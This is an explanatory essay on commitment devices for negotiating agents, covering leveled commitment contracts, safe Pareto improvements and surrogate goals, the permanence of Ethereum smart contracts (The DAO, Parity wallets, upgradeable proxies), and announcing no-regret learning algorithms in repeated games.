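Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed contracts that either side can leave for a set penalty. They designed these for software agents that negotiate on behalf of different owners, which usually made contracts that neither side could leave. Sandholm and Lesser found three problems with instead using a contract that lists what each side must do in every eventuality. The owners may not know all the eventualities, there may be too many combinations to list, and if only one side can observe an event, it may lie about it. A contract with a set penalty avoids all three problems because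 an agent can leave for any reason without proving anything.

The penalties can make a deal possible that neither side would accept if it were fully binding. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, which could describe a shop that needs a delivery and a haulier with one free lorry, each side expects another offer later. The shop's other offer is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, so it averages 50. The haulier's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110 and averages 55. The shop won't sign a binding contract for more than 50, and the haulier won't sign one for less than 55. Suppose they agree on 52.5 instead, with a penalty of 26.25 if the shop withdraws and 30 if the haulier does:

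| | Shop pays on average | Haulier earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 | 55 |
| Binding contract at 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Contract at 52.5 with penalties | 44.94 | 59.81 |

Both parties are better off than with no contract, because they can rely on each other if their other offers are poor, and each can still leave for an exceptionally good one.

Each also has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw first. Suppose the shop's other offer is 24. Leaving would cost it 50.25, including the penalty of 26.25, and that is 2.25 less than staying. But there is an 18 per cent chance that the haulier will withdraw anyway, in which case the shop, if it has waited, is free without paying the penalty. On average, waiting saves the shop about 4.7 and costs it about 1.8, so it waits. The same reasoning keeps a haulier with an offer of 85 from leaving. Both then stay in a contract they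 should have ended, and together they lose 61, the difference between their offers. In equilibrium, the shop leaves only for an offer below 20.5 and the haulier only for one above 90.2. Without the incentive to wait, those thresholds would be 26.25 and 82.5.

These figures are for the case where the two decide at the same moment and both pay if both withdraw. If one has to decide first, the other no longer has a reason to wait, so each would like to decide last. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each side encrypt its decision, send it, and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. Neither can then read the other's choice before making its own, or change its own choice afterwards.

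Even with this waiting, Sandholm and Lesser proved that penalties can leave both sides better off than any fully binding contract, under fairly weak conditions. It is enough that the haulier's possible offers have an upper limit and that the shop's other offer has some chance of being lower than the haulier's average offer. Penalties also let an agent learn by thinking after it signs. It can sign after a rough calculation, work out the contract's value more carefully later, and withdraw if it made a mistake.

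Andersson and Sandholm (2001), in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents*, compared several ways of setting the penalties for leaving a contract, for agents that look ahead and agents that don't. In every setting, the best penalties were low but above zero, and they did better than full commitment or no commitment. In experiments by An and Lesser, agents that negotiated the penalty together with the price achieved more in total than agents with penalties set in other ways. Sandholm and Lesser's calculations assume that both sides know how likely each outside offer is. An agent that never thought of some danger can still leave, but the penalty it agreed to may make leaving too expensive.

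### Time to take a commitment back

Penalties work less well for threats. Suppose Alice's program dares in Chicken but lets her swerve if she pays a penalty F. Against a driver who dares, she loses 1 + F if she swerves and 10 if she crashes. If F is below 9, she would pay and swerve, and the other driver, who can read her program, dares. If F is above 9, the threat works, but she also won't swerve for a car with no driver, because she would lose 10 in that crash too. The option to pay helps her only when a crash would be much worse than usual, such as one with a bus full of passengers.

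An exception that depends on an opponent's behaviour gives the opponent a reason to trigger it. Alice has this problem because the other driver can create the situation in which she would leave. The mill can't cause a soil disease, so the farm doesn't weaken its position by reserving the right to respond to one.

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for letting agents withdraw threats that turn out to clash. It is as if the steering wheel that a driver throws away in Chicken came back once, and the driver could catch it or let it go. The protocol needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, and has three basic rules:

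1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, its maker decides whether to withdraw it and submits the decision in a sealed form that nobody else can read. The maker reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages the maker from announcing it in advance.
3. A decision may depend on another agent's decision only if that agent's delay ended earlier.

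Suppose Alice commits to dare one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. With a delay of one minute, both have time to discover the clash. Bob's delay ends later, so he can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't". This never leaves him worse off than standing firm, because he loses 1 instead of 10 if she stands firm, and still gets to dare if she withdraws. Alice can expect him to do this, so she stands firm.

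A fourth rule allows an earlier decision to depend on a later one if both sides agree. Suppose Bob realises during the delay that they could both stop without losing anything, and offers to pay Alice 0.2 if she gives up her claim. She would then get 0.2 instead of 0, and he would lose 0.2 instead of 1. Without this rule she couldn't accept safely, because Bob could change his mind after she had withdrawn.

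The delay gives agents time to learn what they failed to foresee about each other's commitments. Some operators of blockchain programs use delays for a related purpose. But the delay doesn't help with anything agents learn after it ends, and whoever commits first still has an advantage. An agent can also get around the rules by committing outside the shared system. Or it can announce its decision publicly and let a trusted intermediary seal it, so that nobody who could cancel the commitment has proof of what was submitted. And Bob may stand firm even when giving way would be better for him this time, because he wants future opponents to know that he doesn't give way.

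A more basic objection to any power to revoke a threat is that it encourages the other side to make incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflicts between powerful AI systems, discusses this objection in its current research agenda. Suppose two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. Each could seemingly avoid a clash by promising to drop its demand if the other's is incompatible, but that promise gives the other a strong reason to make an incompatible demand. A system that foresees this may prefer a demand it can't revoke, and accept the risk of a clash.

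The boomerang protocol only partly solves this problem. It gives the conditional choice to Bob, so he yields and Alice is not exploited. Both may accept such a rule if neither knows who will commit first. But an agent that expects to commit before its rivals has less reason to agree to any delay.

### Making conflict less costly

An agent whose demand leads to conflict can keep the demand and change what happens in the conflict. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each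 side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

Suppose the territory is worth 10, each side would lose 3 in a war, whoever wins, and the first side would win 60 per cent of the time. Fighting gives them 3 and 1 on average, while the lottery, with the same odds, gives them 6 and 4. If the representatives would have reached a peaceful agreement, the instruction changes nothing. The parties therefore don't have to estimate how likely a war is, though they do have to know roughly how likely each side would be to win one.

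For program games, DiGiovanni and colleagues define a safe Pareto improvement as a change f that turns each pair of programs p into a new pair f(p). With U for the players' payoffs, it must satisfy:

```
for every pair p:  U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)  for both players
for some pair p:   U(f(p)) > U(p)  for at least one player
```

They show how to build such a change out of programs that renegotiate. Each player begins with a default program, which contains whatever demands the player would have made anyway, and wraps it in the following:

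```
if the other program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two default programs would do
    if both programs map that outcome to the same improvement:
        play that improvement
    else:
        do what the default would have done
else:
    run the default program
```

In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their employers to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite because it expects the other to give way. If the assistants are renegotiating programs, they detect that their default choices clash and switch to the third slot, so both employers get 1. If the defaults had matched because one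 assistant gave way, the programs would have kept that slot.

This exception is harder to exploit than a promise to back down. An assistant that insists and ends up in conflict gets 1 for its employer, no more than it would have got by giving way. If there were a fourth slot worth 2 to each employer, both would do better by switching to it after a clash. But an assistant that would otherwise have given way for 1 might then insist in order to get 2, leaving the other employer with 2 instead of 3.

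DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore look at the lowest payoff each player can get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player is always willing to renegotiate at least as far as this point. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1 for each player. The players don't have to agree on what would be fair, and they don't give up any bargaining power by renegotiating this far.

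The guarantee may be small. In the example of two AI systems with different formulas for fairness, A and B have 10 units to share and B can use at most 5. Every efficient division gives A at least 5, but some give B nothing, so the guarantee is 5 for A and 0 for B. This avoids the war but leaves 5 units unused. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when the players' interests conflict in this way, it is always possible for them to hold beliefs that keep them from doing better than the guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

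Making a safe Pareto improvement requires less knowledge than predicting how others will bargain, but it still requires a good deal. Each program has to recognise that the other renegotiates and work out what both defaults would do, so it must be able to read the other's code. The players must know which outcomes are better for both, and they must have thought of at least one. If nobody had thought of the third slot, the programs would have had nothing to switch to. A player also has to believe that opponents won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

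A surrogate goal is another way to make conflict less harmful. Suppose a company fears that someone will threaten to burn down its warehouse. It commits to treating threats against a worthless shed exactly as it would treat threats against the warehouse, including giving in equally often. Someone who could burn the shed at least as easily would then have no reason to prefer threatening the warehouse. Threats would succeed as often as before, but if one failed and was carried out, the company would lose only the shed.

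Both methods could tempt agents to demand more, because conflict would harm them less. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if the other side's demands stay the same. It is considering a weaker version of this condition, in which an agent's demands mustn't depend on whether the other side takes part, and a stronger one, in which they also mustn't depend on whether the agent expected the other side to take part. The stronger version may be hard to meet if people make many earlier decisions knowing that conflict will be less harmful.

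A surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. If the agent sets its demands first, adopting the goal afterward removes most of what it stood to lose by making them. An agent that waits until it understands the problem better may therefore wait too long.

Committing early can also rule out an improvement that an agent discovers later. The agenda describes developers who, as a sensible precaution, forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if it understood why one would help. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the system couldn't consult a human, but only if they had known about surrogate goals when they wrote the rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks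 advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but isn't certain. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with substantial context, and plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule them out.

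## What has happened to software that could not be changed?

Smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains, are the nearest thing yet to source-code commitments. Since 2015 programmers have used them to write unchangeable rules into software that holds real money. Anyone can inspect a contract, and the computers that share the blockchain's ledger run it as written. On Ethereum, the leading blockchain for such programs, nobody can alter a contract's code once it is in place.

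Researchers on program games and cooperative AI treat smart contracts as commitment devices. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) groups them with program equilibrium and finds that they, too, let players reach efficient outcomes that the ordinary game can't sustain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists them among the tools for delegating commitments to machines, including commitments that depend on events. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), such software will probably be more useful to AI agents in the short term than devices that rely on law or social norms.

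A contract that holds money can also enforce its own result, which Tennenholtz's computer had no authority to do. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma first pay 3 points into a contract that returns the deposit only to players who cooperate. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 2 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns −2 and cooperating earns 0, so both players cooperate. But the contract must be able to detect who defected, which it can do if the moves are payments on the ledger. If the move is a delivery of wheat, someone has to report it, and the contract depends on that report being accurate.

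Of the three conditions for a source-code commitment, smart contracts come closest to meeting the requirement that the code runs as written. Even so, *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever decides the order of transactions can see other people's requests and insert their own just before or after them. Smart contracts are less reliably readable. Ethereum stores the code that machines run, which few people can follow, and the version that programmers can read is public only if the developer publishes it. Two early failures showed that whether a contract can be changed depends on more than its code.

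### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum. A contract held its money, and members bought tokens to vote on what to finance. In June 2016 an attacker exploited an error in the contract to move a large part of the money into an offshoot of the fund. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) wrote on behalf of the Ethereum developers that contracts took much more effort to write than they had expected. By then everyone could see that the contract was faulty, but nobody could correct it.

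The community instead changed the ledger that the software ran on. Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*. Developers would list The DAO and its offshoots, and at block 1,920,000 of the ledger, computers running the new version of Ethereum's software would move all the money in the listed funds into a new contract. Members could then withdraw 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, for every 100 tokens. The change had to be made within a few weeks, because after that The DAO's rules would let the attacker withdraw the money.

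Such a change is called a hard fork, because computers that adopt it end up with a different ledger from those that don't. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision. A vote among holders of ether would set the default in one version of the software, but users could choose the other option.

The fork took place on 20 July 2016. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who added new entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. Members had already received about 4.5 million ether. (The 12 million included money that volunteers had moved out of the attacker's reach.)

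A minority kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin explained that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned it on both ledgers, and that the foundation would put its resources into the new one. The contract's result stood on the old ledger. That September, Fortune (2016) reported that the old ledger's coins were worth $119 million and that the thief still controlled about 5 per cent of them. In their declaration of independence, published by Ethereum Classic, the dissenters defended the original ledger as free from censorship and third-party interference.

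The commitment held on only one of the two ledgers, and most miners chose the other. Neither the contract's programmers nor the attacker could have undone it alone, but a large enough part of the community could, though doing so caused a split. According to Fortune, critics also complained that influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO. An outsider could not easily tell whether these supporters wanted to correct a mistake or rescue an investment.

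### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies, a company that wrote Ethereum software, offered wallets that paid out money only if several owners signed. The wallets relied on one shared contract for their code. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199, apparently by accident, became the owner of that contract and destroyed it. The money was still in the wallets, but they no longer had the code to pay it out. Parity counted 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, according to its report, quoted by the security company Sophos. Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher quoted in Fortune (2017), said only a hard fork could bring the shared contract back.

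Parity could have prevented the loss. According to the law firm Proskauer, a user had pointed out the weakness in August and recommended a step that would have removed it. Parity treated the advice as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update. The step required no change to the shared contract's code, so Parity could have acted on the advice at any time until November. After that, it could only write better code for new wallets, which, as SiliconANGLE (2017) noted, did not help the old ones.

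In December Parity proposed four ways to change Ethereum so that whoever had created a destroyed contract could put a new one in its place. Hacking Distributed (2017), a blog about the security of such systems, objected that this would affect far more than Parity's wallets. Anyone who had written a contract that could destroy itself could replace it with code of their choice. People who had read such a contract and relied on it would have been trusting its author without knowing it. The community couldn't agree on a rescue, and the money stayed locked.

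Several differences might explain why the community reversed the DAO loss but not the Parity freeze. The DAO involved about 23 times as much ether, and a thief stood to profit from it, whereas nobody gained from the Parity freeze. Parity's proposals would also have created a general power to replace contracts. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

Other communities have since overruled their own ledgers for less. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists a hard fork of Gnosis Chain in December 2025 over $9.4 million. In May 2025, voters with 90.9 per cent of the stake on the blockchain Sui had approved the recovery of $162 million from a theft. The paper also cites a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. To judge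 how permanent a contract is, one therefore also has to read the rules of its blockchain and guess what the people who run it would do in a crisis.

### Contracts with replaceable parts

Most authors can't count on a hard fork to correct their mistakes. Many instead divide the contract in two. Users deal with a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that holds the money and the records. The proxy contains little code of its own, and forwards each request to a second contract that contains the actual rules:

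```
on an ordinary request:
    run the code at address T on the proxy's own money and records
on the request "change T to X":
    if the sender has the right to upgrade: set T to X
```

To upgrade the contract, the author publishes new rules at a new address and changes T. The old rules remain unaltered on the ledger, but the proxy no longer uses them. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) therefore distinguishes between changing a contract, which remains impossible, and upgrading it.

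The right to upgrade a contract may belong to one person with a secret key, to a group in which several members must sign, or to token holders who vote. Many contracts add a time lock, which is a required delay between approving a change and executing it. *Data-driven and distributed governance of building facilities management using decentralized autonomous organization* (2026) applies the same arrangement to a building whose members vote on how to run it.

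With a seven-day time lock, others can rely on the current rules for the next seven days but no longer. This is like a one-week commitment that its maker continually renews. It is enough for people who can withdraw their money within a week, but not for the charity's partner, which needs more than four years to recover its costs.

The power to correct errors is also a power to break the promise. Suppose a contract holds 100, and an error in it would lose 5 a day from the moment somebody exploits it. Let q be the chance of such an error and r the chance that the holder of the key decides to steal the money. If nobody can change the contract, an error eventually costs all 100. If the holder can change it at once, errors cost almost nothing, but a dishonest holder can take everything. With a seven-day lock, an error costs 35 before the correction takes effect, and a dishonest holder gets only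 the share s of the money that its owners fail to withdraw in time. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the expected losses are:

```
unchangeable:             100 × q
changeable at once:       100 × r
changeable after 7 days:  35 × q + 100 × r × s
```

If q is 10 per cent, r is 5 per cent and s is one fifth, the losses are 10, 5 and 4.5. If half the money stays behind, the last figure rises to 6, and the lock costs more than it saves. The lock also gives attackers a week to use the correction to find the error in the old code. If an attacker can take everything within minutes, the power to upgrade helps only with errors that the developers find first.

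For this reason some contracts have guardians, accounts with the power to act in an emergency. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that guardians can pause a contract immediately or freeze its users' money, and that some can bypass the time lock and install new code. A guardian who can only pause the contract can't change what it promises, though a long pause may break the promise anyway. In Elem and Talmon's collection of 705 incidents, emergency measures that stopped a single account or function contained the damage about as often as those that stopped a whole system, and were slightly faster at the median. Guardians may therefore need less power than many of them have.

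Upgrades also introduce new errors. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, observe that attackers tend to find the flaws in an unchangeable contract soon after it goes into use. If it survives for years, that is some evidence that it is sound. Upgrade errors typically appear in established contracts, when much more money is at stake. Wang and colleagues collected 37 such incidents, which involved more than $400 million. In 14 of them, with losses of $115 million, someone used an upgrade to insert malicious code. Most of the others came from mistakes, such as new code that overwrote old records.

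### How many contracts can change, and how many do?

Estimates of how many contracts can be upgraded vary widely. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.2 per cent of contracts were proxies and that 32.2 per cent of the proxies allowed upgrades. The other proxies always forward requests to the same code, usually to save the cost of publishing it again. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) looked only at proxies.

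| Study | Contracts examined | Upgradeable | Share of these ever upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasse and colleagues | 44 million on Ethereum | 3% | 0.34% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 50.8 million on Ethereum | about 4.6% | – |
| *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* | 32,186 proxies on Ethereum | – | 1.81% of all proxies |
| Wang and colleagues | Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain | 830,387 contracts | 10% |

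Much of the difference comes from the methods. Qasse and colleagues looked for standard designs and for the public notices that these issue during an upgrade. Wang and colleagues looked for changes in where a contract forwards its requests, and found that 70 per cent of the upgraded contracts didn't follow the two main standards. But they considered only contracts that had already used code from at least two addresses, which leaves out many that had never changed and so raises their percentage. Automatic searches also make mistakes, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) found that about 70 per cent of the contracts an earlier method had identified as upgradeable proxies were false positives.

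Even an upgrade rate of 10 per cent is weak evidence that authors rarely learn anything worth an upgrade, because nobody has much reason to improve a contract that nobody uses. Qasse and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of contracts had recorded only a single transaction, usually the one that created them. Among contracts on Ethereum that followed the most common standard, Wang and colleagues found that 55 per cent had been upgraded at least once. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) reports one contract with 92 upgrades. The counts also miss authors who publish a separate contract and ask their users to move to it, and they include many upgrades that add features rather than correct mistakes.

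### Who holds the keys?

The number of contracts is a poor guide to how much money depends on someone's right to change them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* examined the 500 contracts that hold the most ether and found that those controlled by an administrator's key held about 2.5 million ether. Such keys also control contracts behind some $200 billion in stablecoins (tokens that track an ordinary currency) and other tokenized assets. A thief who obtains one of these keys gains the administrator's powers.

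Control often begins with one person or a small council and later passes to holders of voting tokens, according to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025). A vote makes it harder for one person to break the promise, but *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), which examined the contracts of 48 organizations run by such votes, points out that anyone can buy the tokens anonymously. In February 2022 one buyer collected enough tokens to take over the organization Build Finance, then voted for the power to issue new ones and sold off the organization's holdings. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that some safeguards, such as requiring holders to register or lock up their tokens or letting them delegate their votes, can concentrate power in fewer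 hands.

The key can also pass to a new owner. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* reports 334 contracts with upgrades by different owners. Someone who trusted the original owner may therefore end up depending on an owner they don't know.

Users can protect themselves only if they know who can change a contract and how quickly. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) offers a checklist for bridges, which are systems that move assets between blockchains. It covers how many independent parties must agree to an upgrade by the easiest route, how long the delay is, and whether a guardian can skip it. If a single ordinary key owns the contract, the delay counts as zero. Many users wouldn't discover that the code had changed. Wang and colleagues found that the two main public websites for inspecting contracts failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded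 contracts, or 77 per cent. Users can therefore inspect a contract they rely on and still read the wrong code, or not know that there is other code to read.

All these contracts are simple compared with an AI system. They follow fixed rules, and only the people around them learn from failures. Parity's programmers could write a safer wallet the next day because the unchangeable code bound the old wallets but not them. An agent that handed all its decisions to one unchangeable program would have no such programmers to write a replacement.

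## Can the committed program itself learn?

A program that nobody can change can still adapt its behavior. Tit for tat is only a few lines long, yet it cooperates with an opponent who cooperates and stops when the opponent stops. An agent could therefore answer the objection about lost learning by committing to a program that learns. The source code stays fixed and open to inspection, and only the data in the program's memory changes.

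Tit for tat learns very little, because it remembers only one move. It responds to a defection in the same way whether the opponent has defected once in a thousand rounds or in every round. A more general learning algorithm, like the defender in the security games, keeps a running total for each option and moves towards the better ones. Suppose the farm had committed itself to such an algorithm, with "follow the forecast" and "always plant barley" among the options. If the forecasts turned out to be random, the program would switch to barley after some years, even if its author had never doubted the forecasts. This is still conditioning, since the text determines what the program will do after every possible history. But the program can learn only about the options on its list, so it would never try grazing.

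### Announcing how one will learn

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes this type of commitment as a two-stage game. The learner knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. It first commits to an algorithm that chooses its action in each round from the history so far. The opponent sees the algorithm and then plays a long series of rounds in whatever way serves it best, changing its behaviour as often as it likes. A large company that has to publish its algorithm and then deal with many strangers would be in the learner's position.

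An opponent who can read the algorithm may be able to predict its choices. Suppose the learner has two actions and the opponent's moves determine their payoffs. If the algorithm uses no randomness, the opponent can work out each choice beforehand and give the chosen action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, although playing the same action every round would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds for one of the two actions. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses this argument to show that a learner needs randomness to do well against every possible opponent. The code can be public as long as the opponent cannot predict the random draws.

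One standard method, exponential weights, multiplies an action's weight by a fixed factor for each point the action would have earned, and draws the next action at random in proportion to the weights. If the factor is 2, and one action would have earned 3 points so far and another 1, their weights are 8 and 2, so the program chooses the first action 80 per cent of the time. With k actions, n rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen factor, the average regret is at most

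```
2 × √(ln k / n)
```

For three actions, this is 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.021 after 10,000, whatever the opponent does. An algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero in this way is called a no-regret algorithm.

A no-swap-regret algorithm meets a stricter standard. Take only the rounds in which the learner played one particular action, and ask whether some other action would have done better in those rounds. For a no-swap-regret learner, the average gain from any such replacement shrinks towards zero, for each of its actions. If the opponent plays a<sub>t</sub> and the learner b<sub>t</sub> in round t, and u is the learner's payoff, the two totals are:

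```
regret:       max over b of  sum over t of  [ u(a_t, b)      − u(a_t, b_t) ]
swap regret:  max over π of  sum over t of  [ u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t) ]
```

Here π is any rule for replacing actions, such as playing Middle wherever the learner played Right and keeping every other action the same. With both kinds of algorithm, the expected total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Steering a predictable learner

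The difference matters because an opponent can exploit a learner that has almost no regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, demonstrate this with the following game, in which the opponent chooses the row and the first number is the opponent's payoff. (The payoff of 0.1 stands for a small positive number.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
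| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't achieve this by committing to Bottom, because the learner's best reply is then Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If it commits to playing Top at least half the time, the learner may choose Right, but the opponent's losses from Top then equal or exceed its gains from Bottom. If it nearly always plays Top, the learner chooses Left and the opponent gets 0. The most the opponent can get from any fixed commitment, its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

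Now suppose the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, starts with Left and changes only when another action is strictly ahead. The opponent plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100:

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Top | Left | 0 | 10 |
| 101–111 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −11 |
| 112–200 | Bottom | Right | 178 | 0 |

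After the first 100 rounds, Left is at 10 points, Right at 0 and Middle at −100. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left soon falls behind Right. Middle is now the best reply, but because of its losses in the first half, it catches up only at the very end. The opponent averages 0.89 a round instead of 0.

The learner's total is −1, and its best fixed action would have earned 0, so its regret is only 1. Its swap regret is 90, because Middle would have earned it 89 more points in the 89 rounds it played Right, and replacing Left with Right would have saved another point. This plan would fail against a no-swap-regret learner. As Hartline explains, such a learner keeps a separate tally for the rounds in which it plays each action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new tally, in which Middle is ahead after a single round of Bottom. The learner then moves to Middle, and the opponent loses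 2 points a round.

The learner in the table is crude, but Deng and colleagues prove that a similar plan works against any "mean-based" algorithm, which rarely plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than another's. Exponential weights and several other popular methods are mean-based. In repeated auctions, a seller can exploit a mean-based buyer to the point where the buyer gains nothing from taking part.

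### How much can the opponent gain?

Deng and colleagues also work out what an opponent can secure per round over a long series, provided that each of the learner's actions is uniquely best in some circumstances:

| Learner | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret algorithm | Can always get about the Stackelberg value |
| No-regret, with only two actions | No more than that |
| No-regret, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss | No more than that |
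| No-swap-regret | No more than that |
| Mean-based, with three or more actions | More than that in some games |

The opponent can get the Stackelberg value by playing its best fixed commitment in every round and waiting for the learner to find the best reply. It can't get more than this from a no-swap-regret learner. Suppose we average the opponent's moves over all the rounds in which the learner played Right. Right must be close to the best reply to this average, or the learner would have swap regret. The opponent could therefore have committed to the average mixture and received nearly the same reply, so in those rounds it earned at most about what its best commitment would have earned. The same is true of the learner's other actions.

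The game above needs three actions because, with only two, any no-regret algorithm also has no swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an opponent can get significantly more than its Stackelberg value.

This protection may take a long time to become effective. Hartline gives an example in which the learner earns slightly more from one action than from another, but its choice matters a great deal to the opponent. If the learner's advantage is 0.01 and the opponent's stake is 1, a learner that chooses wrongly half the time has an average regret of only 0.005 but gives the opponent 0.5 a round more than its Stackelberg value of 0. Games with private information, or with several moves in each round, require stronger guarantees than no swap regret. An opponent that faces several learners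 at once can get less than its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners.

### Which algorithm should an agent announce?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms by their menus. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run patterns of play that the opponent can bring about by choosing its moves, such as "Top and Left half the time, Bottom and Right the other half". The opponent picks the pattern it likes best. One algorithm dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent, and clearly better against some.

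Exponential weights and related methods are dominated in large classes of games, so an agent that announces one of them could have chosen a better algorithm without giving anything up. No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm. All no-swap-regret algorithms also offer the same menu, which is contained in the menu of every other no-regret algorithm. They may differ in how they calculate and how fast they learn, but in the long run an opponent has no reason to prefer facing one over another.

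No-swap-regret algorithms aren't always the best choice. There are infinitely many undominated algorithms, and some do better against particular opponents. In some dealings between an employer and a contractor, both sides gain if the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate. A learner that thinks it knows what its opponent wants can expand the no-swap-regret menu with patterns that would suit them both.

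The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much a learner can lose by minimising regret. Regret compares the learner's actions with alternatives while holding the opponent's moves fixed, but a commitment is useful because the opponent's moves depend on it. Two copies of tit for tat each earn 300 points over 100 rounds. Against the same hundred cooperative moves, constant defection would have earned 500, so each copy has a regret of 200. Each time a no-regret learner cooperates, it adds at least 1 to its regret, so it soon defects in almost every round. An opponent who reads its program will defect too, which leaves both with about 1 point a round instead of 3.

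A construction that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use in one of their proofs suggests a remedy. The opponent uses its opening moves to signal which pattern it wants from an enlarged menu, and both players then follow a fixed schedule that produces it. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the learner switches permanently to an ordinary learning algorithm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the schedule could be to cooperate in every round. An opponent who keeps to it earns 3 a round, and one who breaks it soon falls to about 1, so the opponent gains from breaking it only near the end. The learner has fixed the part of its behaviour that the opponent relies on, and can learn once the opponent breaks the schedule. But until then, the learner must keep to the schedule even if it has learned something that makes cooperation a bad idea.

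### Can others trust a program that learns?

Someone who reads a learning program knows how it will respond to any given data, but not which data it will receive. If the program learns only from moves that both sides can see, a partner can run a second copy on the same moves and calculate the odds of each next action. If it also learns from private data, the partner can't do this.

Running the program in advance can still help. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which a company offers an AI assistant to manage a saver's $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the saver and the company share. If it defects, the company takes the entire $150,000. Without any way to check, the saver does not use the assistant. But suppose the saver can pay $7,000 to have a programmer run the assistant's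 code in isolation and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company programs the assistant to defect 7 per cent of the time, and the saver pays for the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it. On average, the saver gains $16,250 and the company $25,000.

The company defects just often enough to make the test worth its price. If the test cost $1,000, the company would defect 1 per cent of the time, but the saver would test as often as before. In some games, however, both sides end up worse off when one can simulate the other. This can happen when they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

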